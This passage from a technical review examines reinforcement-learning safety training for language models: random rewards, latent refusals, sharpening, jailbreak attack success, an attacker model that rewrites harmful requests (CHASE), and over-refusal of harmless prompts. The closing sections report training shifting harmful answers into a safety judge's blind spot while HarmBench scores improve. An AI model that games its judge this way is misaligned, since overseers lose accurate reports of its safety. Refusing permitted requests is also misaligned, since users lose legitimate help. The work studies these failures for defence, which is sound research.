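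In a second experiment, the researchers took a checkpoint from the end of mid-training, which solved 20.5% of the problems, and replaced every question in the prompts with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so the difference came from the instruction. The researchers report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

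They explain these results with a quantity they call reachability, which is the highest average score that any permitted training method can reach from a given model within a fixed budget $B$:

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal A}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{score}(\mathcal A_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\mathcal A$ ranges over the permitted methods. Two models with equal scores can differ greatly in reachability. For example, two OLMo checkpoints each solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%. If the permitted methods exclude feedback on correctness, the average gain from random rewards is a lower limit on how far a model can improve without that feedback.

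The gain from random rewards appeared late in OLMo-2's development. Early in pre-training, correct and random rewards both gave average gains of only about half a point. At the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. Just after mid-training began, random rewards gave an average gain of 26.8 points. The study calls these stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). The last label overstates the effect, since the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across the 12 mid-training checkpoints and exceeded 10 points at only three.

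These results weaken the claim that contamination fully explains the gains, because the test problems were new. They don't show that the models learned arithmetic from random rewards. Mid-training had recently exposed the later checkpoints to similar problems, and the researchers acknowledge that random rewards may only have taught the model a more reliable way to produce answers it could already work out.

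### Best runs and average runs

When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers, its best run gained 66.5 points to reach 80%, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. The other 15 runs therefore gained about 0.4 points each on average. When the same checkpoint trained on its own answers, the gains were less concentrated. The best run gained 43.5 points and the average was 13.7, so at least six of the 16 runs improved.

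Similarly, four of the eight runs from the checkpoint at the start of mid-training produced most of the 26.8-point average gain, and they ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. A researcher who trained that checkpoint once could report either a large gain or almost none. This variation may also explain some of the disagreement about clipping, because a comparison between a few clipped and a few unclipped runs can easily favor either one.

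Reporting the best run also adds information that the random reward lacked. The researchers prove that choosing one of $N$ finished models can convey at most $\log_2 N$ bits about which answers are correct, or 4 bits for 16 runs. Here, 4 bits is enough to pick the model at 80% over 15 that hardly improved. Reachability depends on average scores, so the average gain is the relevant measure. It is also the gain a developer should expect if they can't tell good runs from bad ones.

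### What the explanations predict for safety training

None of these studies trained a model for safety, so their implications for safety training are inferences. One theorem in *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies directly. If training uses no judge or other information about correctness, swapping the definition of a correct answer for its opposite leaves the training process unchanged. Random rewards would therefore produce the same models whether the safety test counted refusals as good or bad. Any average safety gain would have to come from the starting model, the prompts and the training algorithm.

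If clipping causes the gains, random rewards should strengthen the model's usual response, whether that is refusing plain harmful requests or complying with jailbreaks. The effect should disappear when the trainer makes one update per batch. Lee and colleagues trained their chat models that way, so clipping can't have contributed to the fall in attack success they measured.

Contamination has no exact counterpart in safety, because a harmful request has no single correct answer to memorise. The nearest equivalent is a model whose earlier safety training included well-known harmful requests paired with refusals. Random rewards might then bring back those refusals on familiar test prompts but do little on newly written ones. A gain that shrinks on new prompts would fit this explanation, but a judge that only recognises familiar wording could cause the same pattern.

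On Chen and colleagues' account, random rewards should barely move a model that already answers nearly every request safely. They should cause the largest swings where about half the answers are safe, as with jailbreaks that have mixed success. The account gives no reason to expect an average improvement in either case. For two possible answers, Chen and colleagues calculate that unclipped random rewards make a model less decided on average once it gives one of them more than about 82% of the time. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests is past that point, so it might become slightly less safe without clipping.

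The reachability account predicts that gains depend on the starting model and on cues in the prompt. A model that has learned what a refusal looks like but uses it inconsistently would be the most likely to improve. A system prompt that tells the model to decline dangerous requests might act as a cue, as the instruction to solve a mathematics problem does, even if the reward were random. The mix of prompts could matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* cites work by Clay and colleagues (2026) in which Qwen2.5-Math improved under random rewards when trained on mathematics prompts. When trained on general chat prompts, it improved little on one mathematics test and declined on another.

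If Oertell's group is right, the result should change with the software, the prompt format and how answers are extracted in the test. Two safety teams could then train the same model with random rewards and reach opposite conclusions, as the teams studying clipping did.

Variation between runs complicates tests of all these explanations. Suppose one in 16 random-reward runs produces a large safety gain. A comparison with three random-reward runs would include no such gain about 82% of the time ($(15/16)^3\approx0.82$), and the researcher might credit the judge with a gain that random rewards can occasionally produce. If the researcher also kept the safest of several models trained with the judge, that selection would add information about safety that the judge's scores may not have contained.

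## How much safe behaviour is in a model before safety training

GRPO reinforces only answers that the model writes, so elicitation can explain a safety gain only if the model already refuses some harmful requests, or would after a small change. The three views differ on how often this is true. The evidence suggests that most models can write a refusal, but it is less clear whether they can tell which requests to refuse.

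### Refusals from base models

The oldest result comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had not been tuned to refuse. GPT-4 rated 68.6% of Llama's answers and 85.4% of Gemma's as harmful. When the researchers made each answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model write the rest, the harmful share fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma. With four other refusal openings, it was between 2.7% and 16.4%. Their explanation is that models learn in pre-training that text which begins as a refusal rarely goes on to grant the request.

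The model doesn't choose to refuse in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that it can tell which requests to refuse. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that the base model Olmo-3-7B tended to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike when its response opened with "I'm sorry". When the response opened with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its refusals were more selective and closer to those of its tuned versions. Base models also seem to detect harm internally. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a pattern of internal activity that controls refusal in chat models. The same pattern appears in their base models on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, although the base models don't refuse.

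Ordinary GRPO may work largely by making good openings more frequent. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B on mathematics with correct rewards, the probability of its best opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. Given the same preceding text, the trained and untrained models differed mainly in the first two tokens. Supplying the opening to the untrained model raised its MATH-500 score from 42% to 78%, while a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. Qi and colleagues found that safety-tuned models also differed from their base models mostly in the first few tokens.

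These behaviours come from the training data. Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of Olmo's late pre-training text and retrained the model. When its answers opened with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, against 2.4% without the edit. How much refusal behaviour a base model has probably also depends on what its developer put into the data.

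### Reasoning models trained on their own refusals

Reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before answering, often comply with harmful requests. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, start from the hypothesis that such a model can still recognise harm but that its habit of following instructions hides this. Their method has four steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the model.
2. Put an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the copy that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. Give it harmless prompts unchanged.
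3. Discard every answer that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, rates unsafe.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the remaining answers, without the instruction.

They applied this to Alibaba's Qwen3 models and to the R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models to imitate its reasoning model R1. The table shows how often the copy still gave an unsafe answer in step 2 and how the model changed after step 4. The figures for harmful answers come from HarmBench, and those for refusals of harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of prompts that only sound dangerous.

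| Model | Unsafe answers despite the instruction | Harmful answers, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.8% | 68.4% → 40.4% | 5.2% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.3% | 52.7% → 28.7% | 1.2% → 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 38.2% → 9.6% | 0.8% → 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2% | 35.1% → 9.1% | 0.4% → 1.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 12.9% | 67.3% → 53.0% | 0% → 1.2% |
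| R1-Distill-7B | 2.9% | 57.0% → 40.2% | 1.2% → 0.4% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 0.5% | 52.3% → 27.1% | 0.4% → 1.6% |

With a two-sentence instruction, the larger models gave answers that Llama Guard almost always classified as safe. This is strong evidence that they could already refuse. The training still gave the models information, because the researchers had sorted the prompts into harmful and harmless beforehand, and the instruction gave the model that label.

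The evidence that safe behaviour was already present is weaker for the smallest R1-Distill model. It obeyed the instruction about 87% of the time, but after training on its own refusals it still gave harmful answers to more than half of the HarmBench requests. Training it on answers from Qwen3-1.7B improved its safety average (the mean of three harmful-answer rates and the over-refusal rate) by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 points from training on its own answers.

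As a control, Lee, Park and colleagues dropped the refusal instruction, sampled five answers to each prompt, and kept a prompt only if all five were safe. Training on this data did not help. Qwen3-8B's safety average, where lower is safer, went from 19.6% to 21.3%, compared with 4.5% when the instruction was kept. A prompt that the model refuses 70% of the time passes this filter with probability $0.7^5\approx0.17$, and one that it refuses 30% of the time passes with probability $0.3^5\approx0.002$. The data therefore came almost entirely from prompts that the model already tended to answer safely, so it had little left to learn from them.

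The researchers also compared ThinkSafe with GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B. The GRPO reward was Llama Guard's probability that the answer was safe, plus a point for correct formatting, with eight answers sampled per prompt. GRPO lowered the safety average (lower is better) from 48.2% to 37.0% in 21.3 hours. ThinkSafe lowered it to 29.7% in about three hours, including data generation, but scored slightly lower on reasoning tests (44.0% against 45.7%). The difference in safety is probably because ThinkSafe's instruction produced refusals on almost every harmful prompt, while GRPO relied on the model refusing unprompted. The comparison covers one small model, and Llama Guard both filtered the training answers and scored the harmfulness tests. Filtering with a different classifier gave almost the same result, so the gain doesn't seem to come from fitting Llama Guard's quirks.

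### A thousand examples

If a model already has safe behaviour, a small amount of training should be enough to bring it out. Wang, Tu and colleagues (*STAR-1*, 2025) fine-tuned five R1-Distill models on 1,000 examples. To make these examples, they had DeepSeek-R1 answer 41,000 harmful requests while reasoning from a written safety policy, had GPT-4o score the results, and kept a balanced selection of those with perfect scores. The safety rate below is the share of safe answers on four tests.

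| Size of model | Instruction-tuned version | R1-Distill version | R1-Distill after STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 81.6% | 35.8% | 90.3% |
| 7B | 80.7% | 45.4% | 93.3% |
| 8B | 85.0% | 55.7% | 94.6% |
| 14B | 86.5% | 64.5% | 95.6% |
| 32B | 88.0% | 68.4% | 96.1% |

Wang, Tu and colleagues point out that the safety gain shrinks as models grow, from 54.5 points to 27.7. But the larger models had fewer unsafe answers to remove. Training removed 85% of the unsafe answers at the smallest size and about 88% at each of the others.

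A thousand examples seem too few to teach a model what harm is, which supports the view that training draws out safe behaviour the model already had. But the examples were still informative, because a much larger model wrote them, and their reasoning mattered more for the smaller model. When trained on only the final answers, the 1.5B model reached 54.1% instead of 90.3%, while the 8B model reached 89.5% instead of 94.6%. The smaller model may have needed to learn how to reason about safety, whereas the larger one mostly needed to be told to refuse.

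Studies of STAR-1 report very different effects. Wang, Tu and colleagues raised the 7B model's safe answers on the StrongREJECT test from 36.1% to 99.0%, but when Lee, Park and colleagues repeated the training, safe answers rose from 36.4% to only 52.1%. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that STAR-1 raised this model's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 1.6% to 36.4%, while Lee, Park and colleagues measured 2.4%. Both differences would make sense if the repeat run changed the model less. It trained only a small add-on to the weights, whereas the original run updated all of them. Its low refusal rate on harmless prompts may therefore just reflect weak training.

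### Hidden or removed

The STAR-1 table suggests that distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, destroys safety, but it can't show how much, because the instruction-tuned models are separately tuned relatives of the distilled ones and not their starting points. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilling reasoning ability into a model systematically weakens its safety, whether or not the model reasons before answering. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), even training on another model's safe responses made jailbreaks more successful. Training only on simple refusals reversed this for two of the three models, which suggests that much of the loss came from the choice of training data.

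A rise in harmful answers doesn't show whether a model has lost the ability to refuse or stopped using it. Internal measurements are more informative. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that several reasoning models show signs of refusal early in their reasoning, but these drop sharply just before the final answer, which suggests that refusal is suppressed rather than lost. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that R1-Distill-Llama-8B's decision to refuse some prompts depends on the first sentence of its reasoning, and that first sentences with similar meanings led to consistently different outcomes. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the decision formed gradually.

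The ability to refuse seems suppressed in the larger distilled models, since a two-sentence instruction restores their refusals. The smallest model may have lost part of that ability, or never had it.

### What pure sharpening does to each prompt

Suppose training has no information about safety and only makes the model's most common kind of answer to each prompt more common. This is sharpening. A simple model of it multiplies the log-odds of a refusal by some factor $\gamma>1$, which turns a refusal rate $p$ into

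$$p'=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma=2$, the refusal rate rises from 70% to 84.5% on a prompt that the model usually refuses, and falls from 30% to 15.5% on one that it usually answers. With $\gamma=4$, the rates become 96.7% and 3.3%. Further sharpening moves them towards 100% and 0%.

The effect of training on attack success depends on the mix of prompts. If the model initially refuses four-fifths of the test prompts 70% of the time and the rest 30% of the time, training lowers attack success from 38% to 20%. With the proportions swapped, training raises it from 62% to 80%. In the limit, attack success equals the share of prompts to which the model's usual answer is harmful. Researchers can estimate that share before training by sampling several answers to each prompt.

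Coin-toss rewards don't reliably sharpen a model, but majority-vote rewards, which reinforce answers that match the most common one, come close to doing so. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward the probability of the most common answer goes to 1, even if that answer is wrong. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves a similar result for the average reward, ignoring sampling noise. The result is less certain with noise, and *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) argues that the outcome stays random even when the training steps are small. If a model refuses a prompt 70% of the time, about 6% of groups of eight answers are mostly harmful, and another 14% are tied. A few mostly harmful groups early in training could push the model toward harmful answers to that prompt.

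For a small amount of sharpening, the change in the refusal rate is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The refusal rate rises on prompts that the model already refuses more than half the time and falls on prompts that it refuses less than half the time. The rise is largest for prompts refused about 82% of the time, and the fall is largest at about 18%. The rate doesn't change on prompts that the model always or never refuses.

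*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 876 harmful prompts under 20 sampling settings. The model made the same decision to refuse or comply every time on 68% of prompts. Its decision changed at least once on the other 32%, but only 14.3% were substantially unstable. Some of the changes were probably errors by the judge, since a second judge found changes on 27.3% of prompts. Sharpening could therefore affect at most about a third of these prompts.

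With a judge's signal, by contrast, the share of safe answers in Rad and colleagues' equation grows on every prompt that the model refuses sometimes but not always, as long as $J$ is positive. For the judge in the earlier example ($J=0.78$), a prompt that the model refuses 30% of the time improves at almost exactly the same speed as one it refuses 70% of the time. A prompt it refuses 5% of the time still improves, but at about a fifteenth of that speed.

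The two explanations therefore imply different results on individual prompts. Elicited gains should be concentrated on prompts the model already refuses more than half the time, and results should get worse on prompts it refuses less than half the time. A judge with a real signal can improve results on both kinds of prompt.

### A test with majority votes

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, came close to testing the sharpening prediction. They trained five small chat models with GRPO and majority-vote rewards on competition mathematics problems mixed with jailbreak prompts. Training used no safety judge. They measured attack success on each of three jailbreak sets, using prompts left out of training.

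Attack success fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and jailbreak set, stayed level in one, and rose in one. Most of the falls are consistent with sharpening, because the models already resisted most of the prompts. The three cases in which attacks succeeded more than half the time before training are more informative, because sharpening should make attacks succeed more often there. Attack success rose from 82% to 94% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but it barely changed for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 90% to 88%, and fell from 74% to 0% for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct.

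Khattar and colleagues trace this asymmetry to how the software counts votes. It uses the end of each answer as its label, and refusals tend to end the same way, while harmful answers end in many different ways. Refusals that make up 26% of the answers can then have the most common label, because the other 74% are split among many labels. The reward favoured refusals because they are so uniform, although it contained no judgement about safety. This is the clearest sign that safety training could appear to work without a safety signal. However, every model scored lower in mathematics than it did after the same training without jailbreak prompts.

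The experiment also shows why predictions for individual prompts can't be exact, since all prompts share the same weights and training on one can change the model's responses to others. When Khattar and colleagues mixed in harmless instructions instead of jailbreaks, attack success on jailbreaks rose in all three models they plotted, apparently because training strengthened compliance in general. Similarly, a model that refuses a jailbreak 30% of the time could come to refuse it more often just because training made it refuse similar requests more often. Improvement on seldom-refused prompts is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a judge provides a signal.

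### How refusal differs from code reasoning

Spurious rewards brought out more code reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which raised its score because code reasoning was useful on most of the test problems. Refusal is right only for harmful requests, so training that makes a model refuse more often across all requests lowers attack success but also makes the model less useful. In an extreme case, Lee, Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on immediate refusals with a fixed line of reasoning. The model then refused 83.6% of harmless XSTest prompts and still gave harmful answers to 43.9% of HarmBench requests.

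Refusal is also easier to produce. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", so training can change the outcome by changing a few words. But Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Refuse without Refusal* that training on stock refusal phrases teaches models to react to surface features, such as the word "shoot" in a question about photography. Training only on the explanations for refusing reduced these false refusals and kept safety about the same.

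Sharpening each prompt separately can at most double a model's over-refusal rate, because it raises refusals only on requests the model already refuses at least half the time. If a model refuses 18% of harmless requests on average, at most 36% of them can be of that kind. In the runs with a commercial judge described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 18% on the hard set of harmless requests and ended well above 36% both times, so this kind of sharpening can't explain the whole rise.

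## What safety experiments show about the judge's contribution

If a safety gain comes from the judge's information, it should shrink when the judge gets worse or when the reward carries less of that information. If GRPO mostly draws out refusals the model could already write, the choice of reward should matter much less. A few teams have varied the judge or the reward in safety training, and their results suggest that the form of the reward matters a good deal and the judge's accuracy matters less than one might expect. But these teams mostly compared one informative reward with another, so their results can't show how much of a gain would remain if the scores carried no information.

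### Six rewards on two chat models

Lee and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step. Their main judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns only a probability for a fixed question. About 40% of the prompts were harmful, and the rest were general instructions and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

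For harmful prompts, the basic reward was one minus Jev's probability that the answer was harmful. For all other prompts, it was one minus the probability that the answer was a refusal. The researchers had sorted the prompts beforehand, so the reward also carried their own information about which requests were harmful. They compared six versions:

- **Probability:** the basic reward.
- **Yes or no:** Jev's probability of harm, cut at 0.5 to give a reward of 1 or 0.
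- **Second opinion:** the probability, except that a verdict from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini replaced it when Jev was unsure.
- **Second judge only:** gpt-4o-mini's yes-or-no verdict on every answer to a harmful prompt.
- **Helpfulness added:** the basic reward, plus a helpfulness score on the other prompts.
- **WildGuard:** the probability from WildGuard, an open safety classifier, in place of Jev's.

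The table shows results after 300 steps for the two runs of each version. The "hard harmless requests" come from OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal test mentioned earlier. The win rate is how often another model preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions.

| Model and reward | Attack success (HarmBench) | Hard harmless requests refused | Win rate against untrained model |
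|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Yes or no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Second opinion | 2.3%, 9.7% | 49.7%, 39.3% | 17.0%, 26.2% |
| Second judge only | 6.0%, 7.7% | 29.7%, 31.5% | 25.3%, 33.1% |
| Helpfulness added | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| WildGuard | 4.0%, 6.3% | 59.1%, 19.6% | 40.3%, 45.2% |
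| Qwen, before training | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Second opinion | 6.0%, 23.7% | 74.3%, 17.7% | 13.3%, 20.0% |
| Second judge only | 17.0%, 19.7% | 19.2%, 15.5% | 17.8%, 25.6% |
| Helpfulness added | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

Attack success fell in every run, though by only 0.3 points in one Qwen run. None of the six versions used random or shuffled scores, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the judge and how much from behaviour that any similar training would have drawn out. Llama already answered 71% of the HarmBench requests safely, so training had plenty of refusals to amplify.

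With the probability reward, Llama became safer and also refused fewer of the hard harmless requests, so a general shift towards refusing can't explain the result. The judge's scores could explain it, because they rewarded refusals on harmful prompts and penalised them elsewhere. But the result also fits a strengthening of the model's usual response to each prompt, which would leave over-refusal unchanged or lower it.

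Most of the large safety gains on Qwen came with a general increase in refusals. The four runs that ended with an attack success of 6% or less refused between 48% and 77% of the hard harmless requests, while the other four, with attack success of 11.7% or more, refused between 16% and 27%. The training penalised refusals on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but refusals probably spread between similar prompts faster than the penalty could undo them.

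The probability reward also made answers worse. Llama's average AlpacaEval answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other, presumably because the reward on harmless prompts depended only on whether the model refused. Adding the helpfulness score fixed most of this. Llama then beat its untrained version in both runs, and attack success stayed at 3.3% or lower.

### One judge, two forms of reward

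Comparing the probability and yes-or-no rewards on Llama is the best test of whether the judge's information matters, because both use Jev and differ only in how much of its output reaches the model. At the end of training, attack success averaged 9.7% with the probability reward and 16.5% with the yes-or-no reward. One of the two probability runs did no better than the yes-or-no runs, so the difference is doubtful on these numbers alone.

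Lee and colleagues also tested each run after 100 and 200 steps. Averaged over all three tests and both runs, attack success was 7.3% with the probability reward and 18.7% with the yes-or-no reward. This is better evidence for a difference, but there were only two runs per reward, and results varied widely within runs. One probability run reached 1.3% at step 200 and returned to 15.3% by step 300. A Llama run with gpt-4o-mini as the only judge of harm went from 28.7% before training to 73.0% at step 100, then to 1.7% at step 200. The researchers could not explain the worst of these swings. They note that attack success often differs more between steps of one run than between rewards at the same step.

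These swings also matter for elicitation. In one run, attack success more than doubled partway through training even though the judge gave a real signal, so updates that have little to do with safety can evidently move these models a long way in either direction. A developer who stopped that run at step 100 would have concluded that the judge made the model dangerous.

### How few groups carry a signal

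The two rewards also differ in how often they produce an update. On Llama, 92% of groups were silent with the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70 to 75% with the probability. Each step included about 13 harmful prompts, so the yes-or-no reward gave roughly one useful group per step, or about 300 in the whole run, while the probability reward gave between 950 and 1,150. On Qwen, 40% of groups were silent with the probability, and about 85% were silent with gpt-4o-mini's verdicts.

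Lee and colleagues describe the yes-or-no signal as sparse but oversized, because its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.41 in the groups where they varied, compared with 0.06 for the probability reward. GRPO's normalisation removes this difference in scale, but the two rewards still differ in how many updates they produce and in what those updates compare. The probability reward ranks answers that get the same yes-or-no score, such as two refusals that Jev rates 1% and 3% likely to be harmful.

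More updates could help because they give the model more of the judge's information, or because frequent updates of any kind bring out refusal behavior the model already has. The first explanation is more likely, because coin-toss rewards produce updates in nearly every group but don't push the model in any direction on average. No run in the study tests this directly.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *InvThink* when they compared two safety rewards on Qwen3-8B. Their method fine-tunes a model to list possible harms before it answers, then applies GRPO with groups of four answers. One reward came from OpenAI's Moderation API, which returns a risk score for each category of harm. The other was WildGuard's yes-or-no verdict. They ran the comparison on two starting models, one with ordinary safety fine-tuning and one with their own.

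| Training of Qwen3-8B | SafetyBench accuracy (higher is better) | TRIDENT harmfulness, 1 to 5 (lower is better) | Harmful actions in Insider Threat tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.82 | 1.95 | 4% |
| + GRPO with WildGuard verdicts | 0.78 | 1.83 | 5% |
| + GRPO with Moderation API scores | 0.85 | 1.62 | 2% |
| InvThink fine-tuning | 0.87 | 1.58 | 1% |
| + GRPO with WildGuard verdicts | 0.83 | 1.62 | 2% |
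| + GRPO with Moderation API scores | 0.89 | 1.22 | 0% |

With the Moderation API as the judge, all six results were better than with fine-tuning alone. With WildGuard, five of the six were slightly worse. If GRPO drew out safe behaviour regardless of the reward, both judges should have helped, so the comparison suggests that the judge's scores contribute. It doesn't show that the judge's accuracy contributes, since Kim and colleagues consider WildGuard better at detecting harmful content. They credit the Moderation API's finer scale, which can rank four answers that would all pass WildGuard.

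WildGuard may have failed because it rarely updated the model, which weakens the comparison. A model that has already had safety fine-tuning gives mostly safe answers, so a yes-or-no judge would give the same reward to all four answers in most groups, and those groups would have no effect on training. Elicitation would then have had little chance to work either. The WildGuard results also have no error bars. WildGuard did much better as a reward for Llama in an experiment by Lee and colleagues that used its probability instead of its verdict, although the models and tests differ.

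The TRIDENT results raise another doubt about the judge's contribution. TRIDENT tests professional ethics in law, medicine and finance, while the Moderation API mainly detects content such as hate, violence and self-harm. The reward therefore captured little of what TRIDENT measures, yet TRIDENT scores improved the most. General caution would produce this result. The finished model refused 36.1% of the harmless XSTest prompts, and a penalty for unnecessary refusals lowered that only to 32.0%. Much of this caution may come from the fine-tuning stage, since a related model that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned only on refusals refused 98% of those prompts.

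### Refusals that rose from zero

Another experiment appears to show safety improving with almost no signal. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model to rewrite harmful requests until Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied, then trained Llama to resist the rewrites. In the GRPO stage, about half of the roughly 1,600 prompts were plain harmful requests, which Llama already refused, and half were successful rewrites. Answers that complied scored 0, while refusals scored at least 0.55, with a higher score if another model rated them well explained. After this stage, Llama refused 48% of the rewrites, up from 0%.

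The researchers argue that both halves of the training data gave a near-zero signal, because Llama refused nearly every plain request and complied with nearly every rewrite. On that account, the gain looks like elicitation. But the reward clearly favoured refusal. If Llama refused a rewrite 2% of the time, about 11% of its groups of six answers would contain a refusal. A single refusal among five compliant answers gets an advantage of +2.24, whatever its quality score, and each compliant answer gets −0.45. Such groups were rare, but each pushed Llama strongly towards refusing. On the plain requests, refusals of different quality also got different scores, and GRPO turns those differences into full-sized advantages.

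*CHASE* shows that a sparse reward can change a model a lot. The refusals may well have been latent in Llama, as the elicitation view holds, but the reward selected them.

The rise from 0% to 48% probably overstates the effect of training. The rewrites were in the training set because Llama had complied with them, so the starting figure had to be 0%. Llama refuses many harmful prompts on some attempts and complies on others, so it would probably have refused some of the rewrites on a second try without training. The 48% also seems to have been measured on the training prompts.

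For the later results, the researchers added a second stage, fine-tuning the model on its best refusals and on ordinary helpful answers. When none of the GRPO-trained model's answers to a rewrite was a refusal, another model supplied one. StrongREJECT scores, which measure how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, then fell by an average of 43.2% across five kinds of attack not used in training. The finished model complied with only 44.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and with only 8% of those set in a game or a story. Lee and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 8% on these prompts for the same Llama model before any of this training.

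In one comparison, *CHASE* kept the reward fixed and changed the training prompts. Markasserithodi and colleagues replaced their attacker's rewrites with prompts from PAIR, an existing attack program, and the average reduction fell from 43.2% to 28.6%. Against PAIR itself, the PAIR-trained model achieved reductions of 72% and 87% on the two test sets, compared with 20% and 28% for the original version. A safety gain therefore depends on which harmful prompts the model trains on, as well as on the judge and the model's existing behaviour.

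### Mistakes that safety judges share

Real judges make mistakes that depend on what an answer contains. Before training, Lee and colleagues checked Jev on 1,609 human-labelled answers, 267 of them harmful. Jev's F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, was 0.768. This score and the number of harmful answers Jev confidently passed put $J$ between about 0.62 and 0.80, assuming a cut-off of 0.5. Under the theory of random error, a judge in this range should work well.

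The researchers treated a verdict as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 93%. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful answers but never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the threshold to 99% reduced confident misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of harmful answers, but it would have left Jev unsure about 63% of all answers.

Of the 30 answers that Jev confidently missed, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If their errors were independent of Jev's, each would have missed only about three. A second judge of the same kind would therefore catch about half of what Jev misses. A new version of Jev did not help either. It had 29 confident misses and agreed with the old version on at least 98% of answers.

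Not every weakness is easy for a policy to exploit. Sentences added to 801 harmful answers, such as a claim that the answer was safe or an appeal to authority, changed at most 1.7% of Jev's verdicts and none of the confident ones. Jev's blind spot seems to concern the substance of an answer more than phrases a model could tack on.

### Harm that moved into the blind spot

To see whether training exploited this blind spot, Lee and colleagues had two other models score the training answers without affecting the reward. The main reference judge was Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The researchers measured "passed harm", the share of all answers to harmful prompts that a reference judge labeled harmful but the training judge confidently passed. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 for Llama.

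| Reward and run | Harmful answers (Qwen3Guard) | Passed harm (Qwen3Guard) | Passed harm (gpt-oss-120b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Yes or no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| Yes or no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
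| WildGuard, run 1 | 8.8% → 0.4% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
| WildGuard, run 2 | 10.1% → 0.6% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

If Jev's errors were random, it would pass a constant share of the harmful answers throughout training. With the probability reward, the share it confidently passed rose from 14% to 18% in one run and from 13% to 32% in the other, because training was faster at removing the harm Jev could detect than the harm it couldn't. The total amount of harm Jev passed still fell in all 11 runs that used its probability without the second opinion, across both models, although four of the decreases were too small to be sure of.

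With the yes-or-no reward, passed harm rose by 1.5 points in one run and 1.7 in the other. In the first run, the remaining harmful answers fell by only about two points, so the increase cancelled most of the improvement. Attack success on HarmBench still dropped from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who looked only at that test would have approved the reward.

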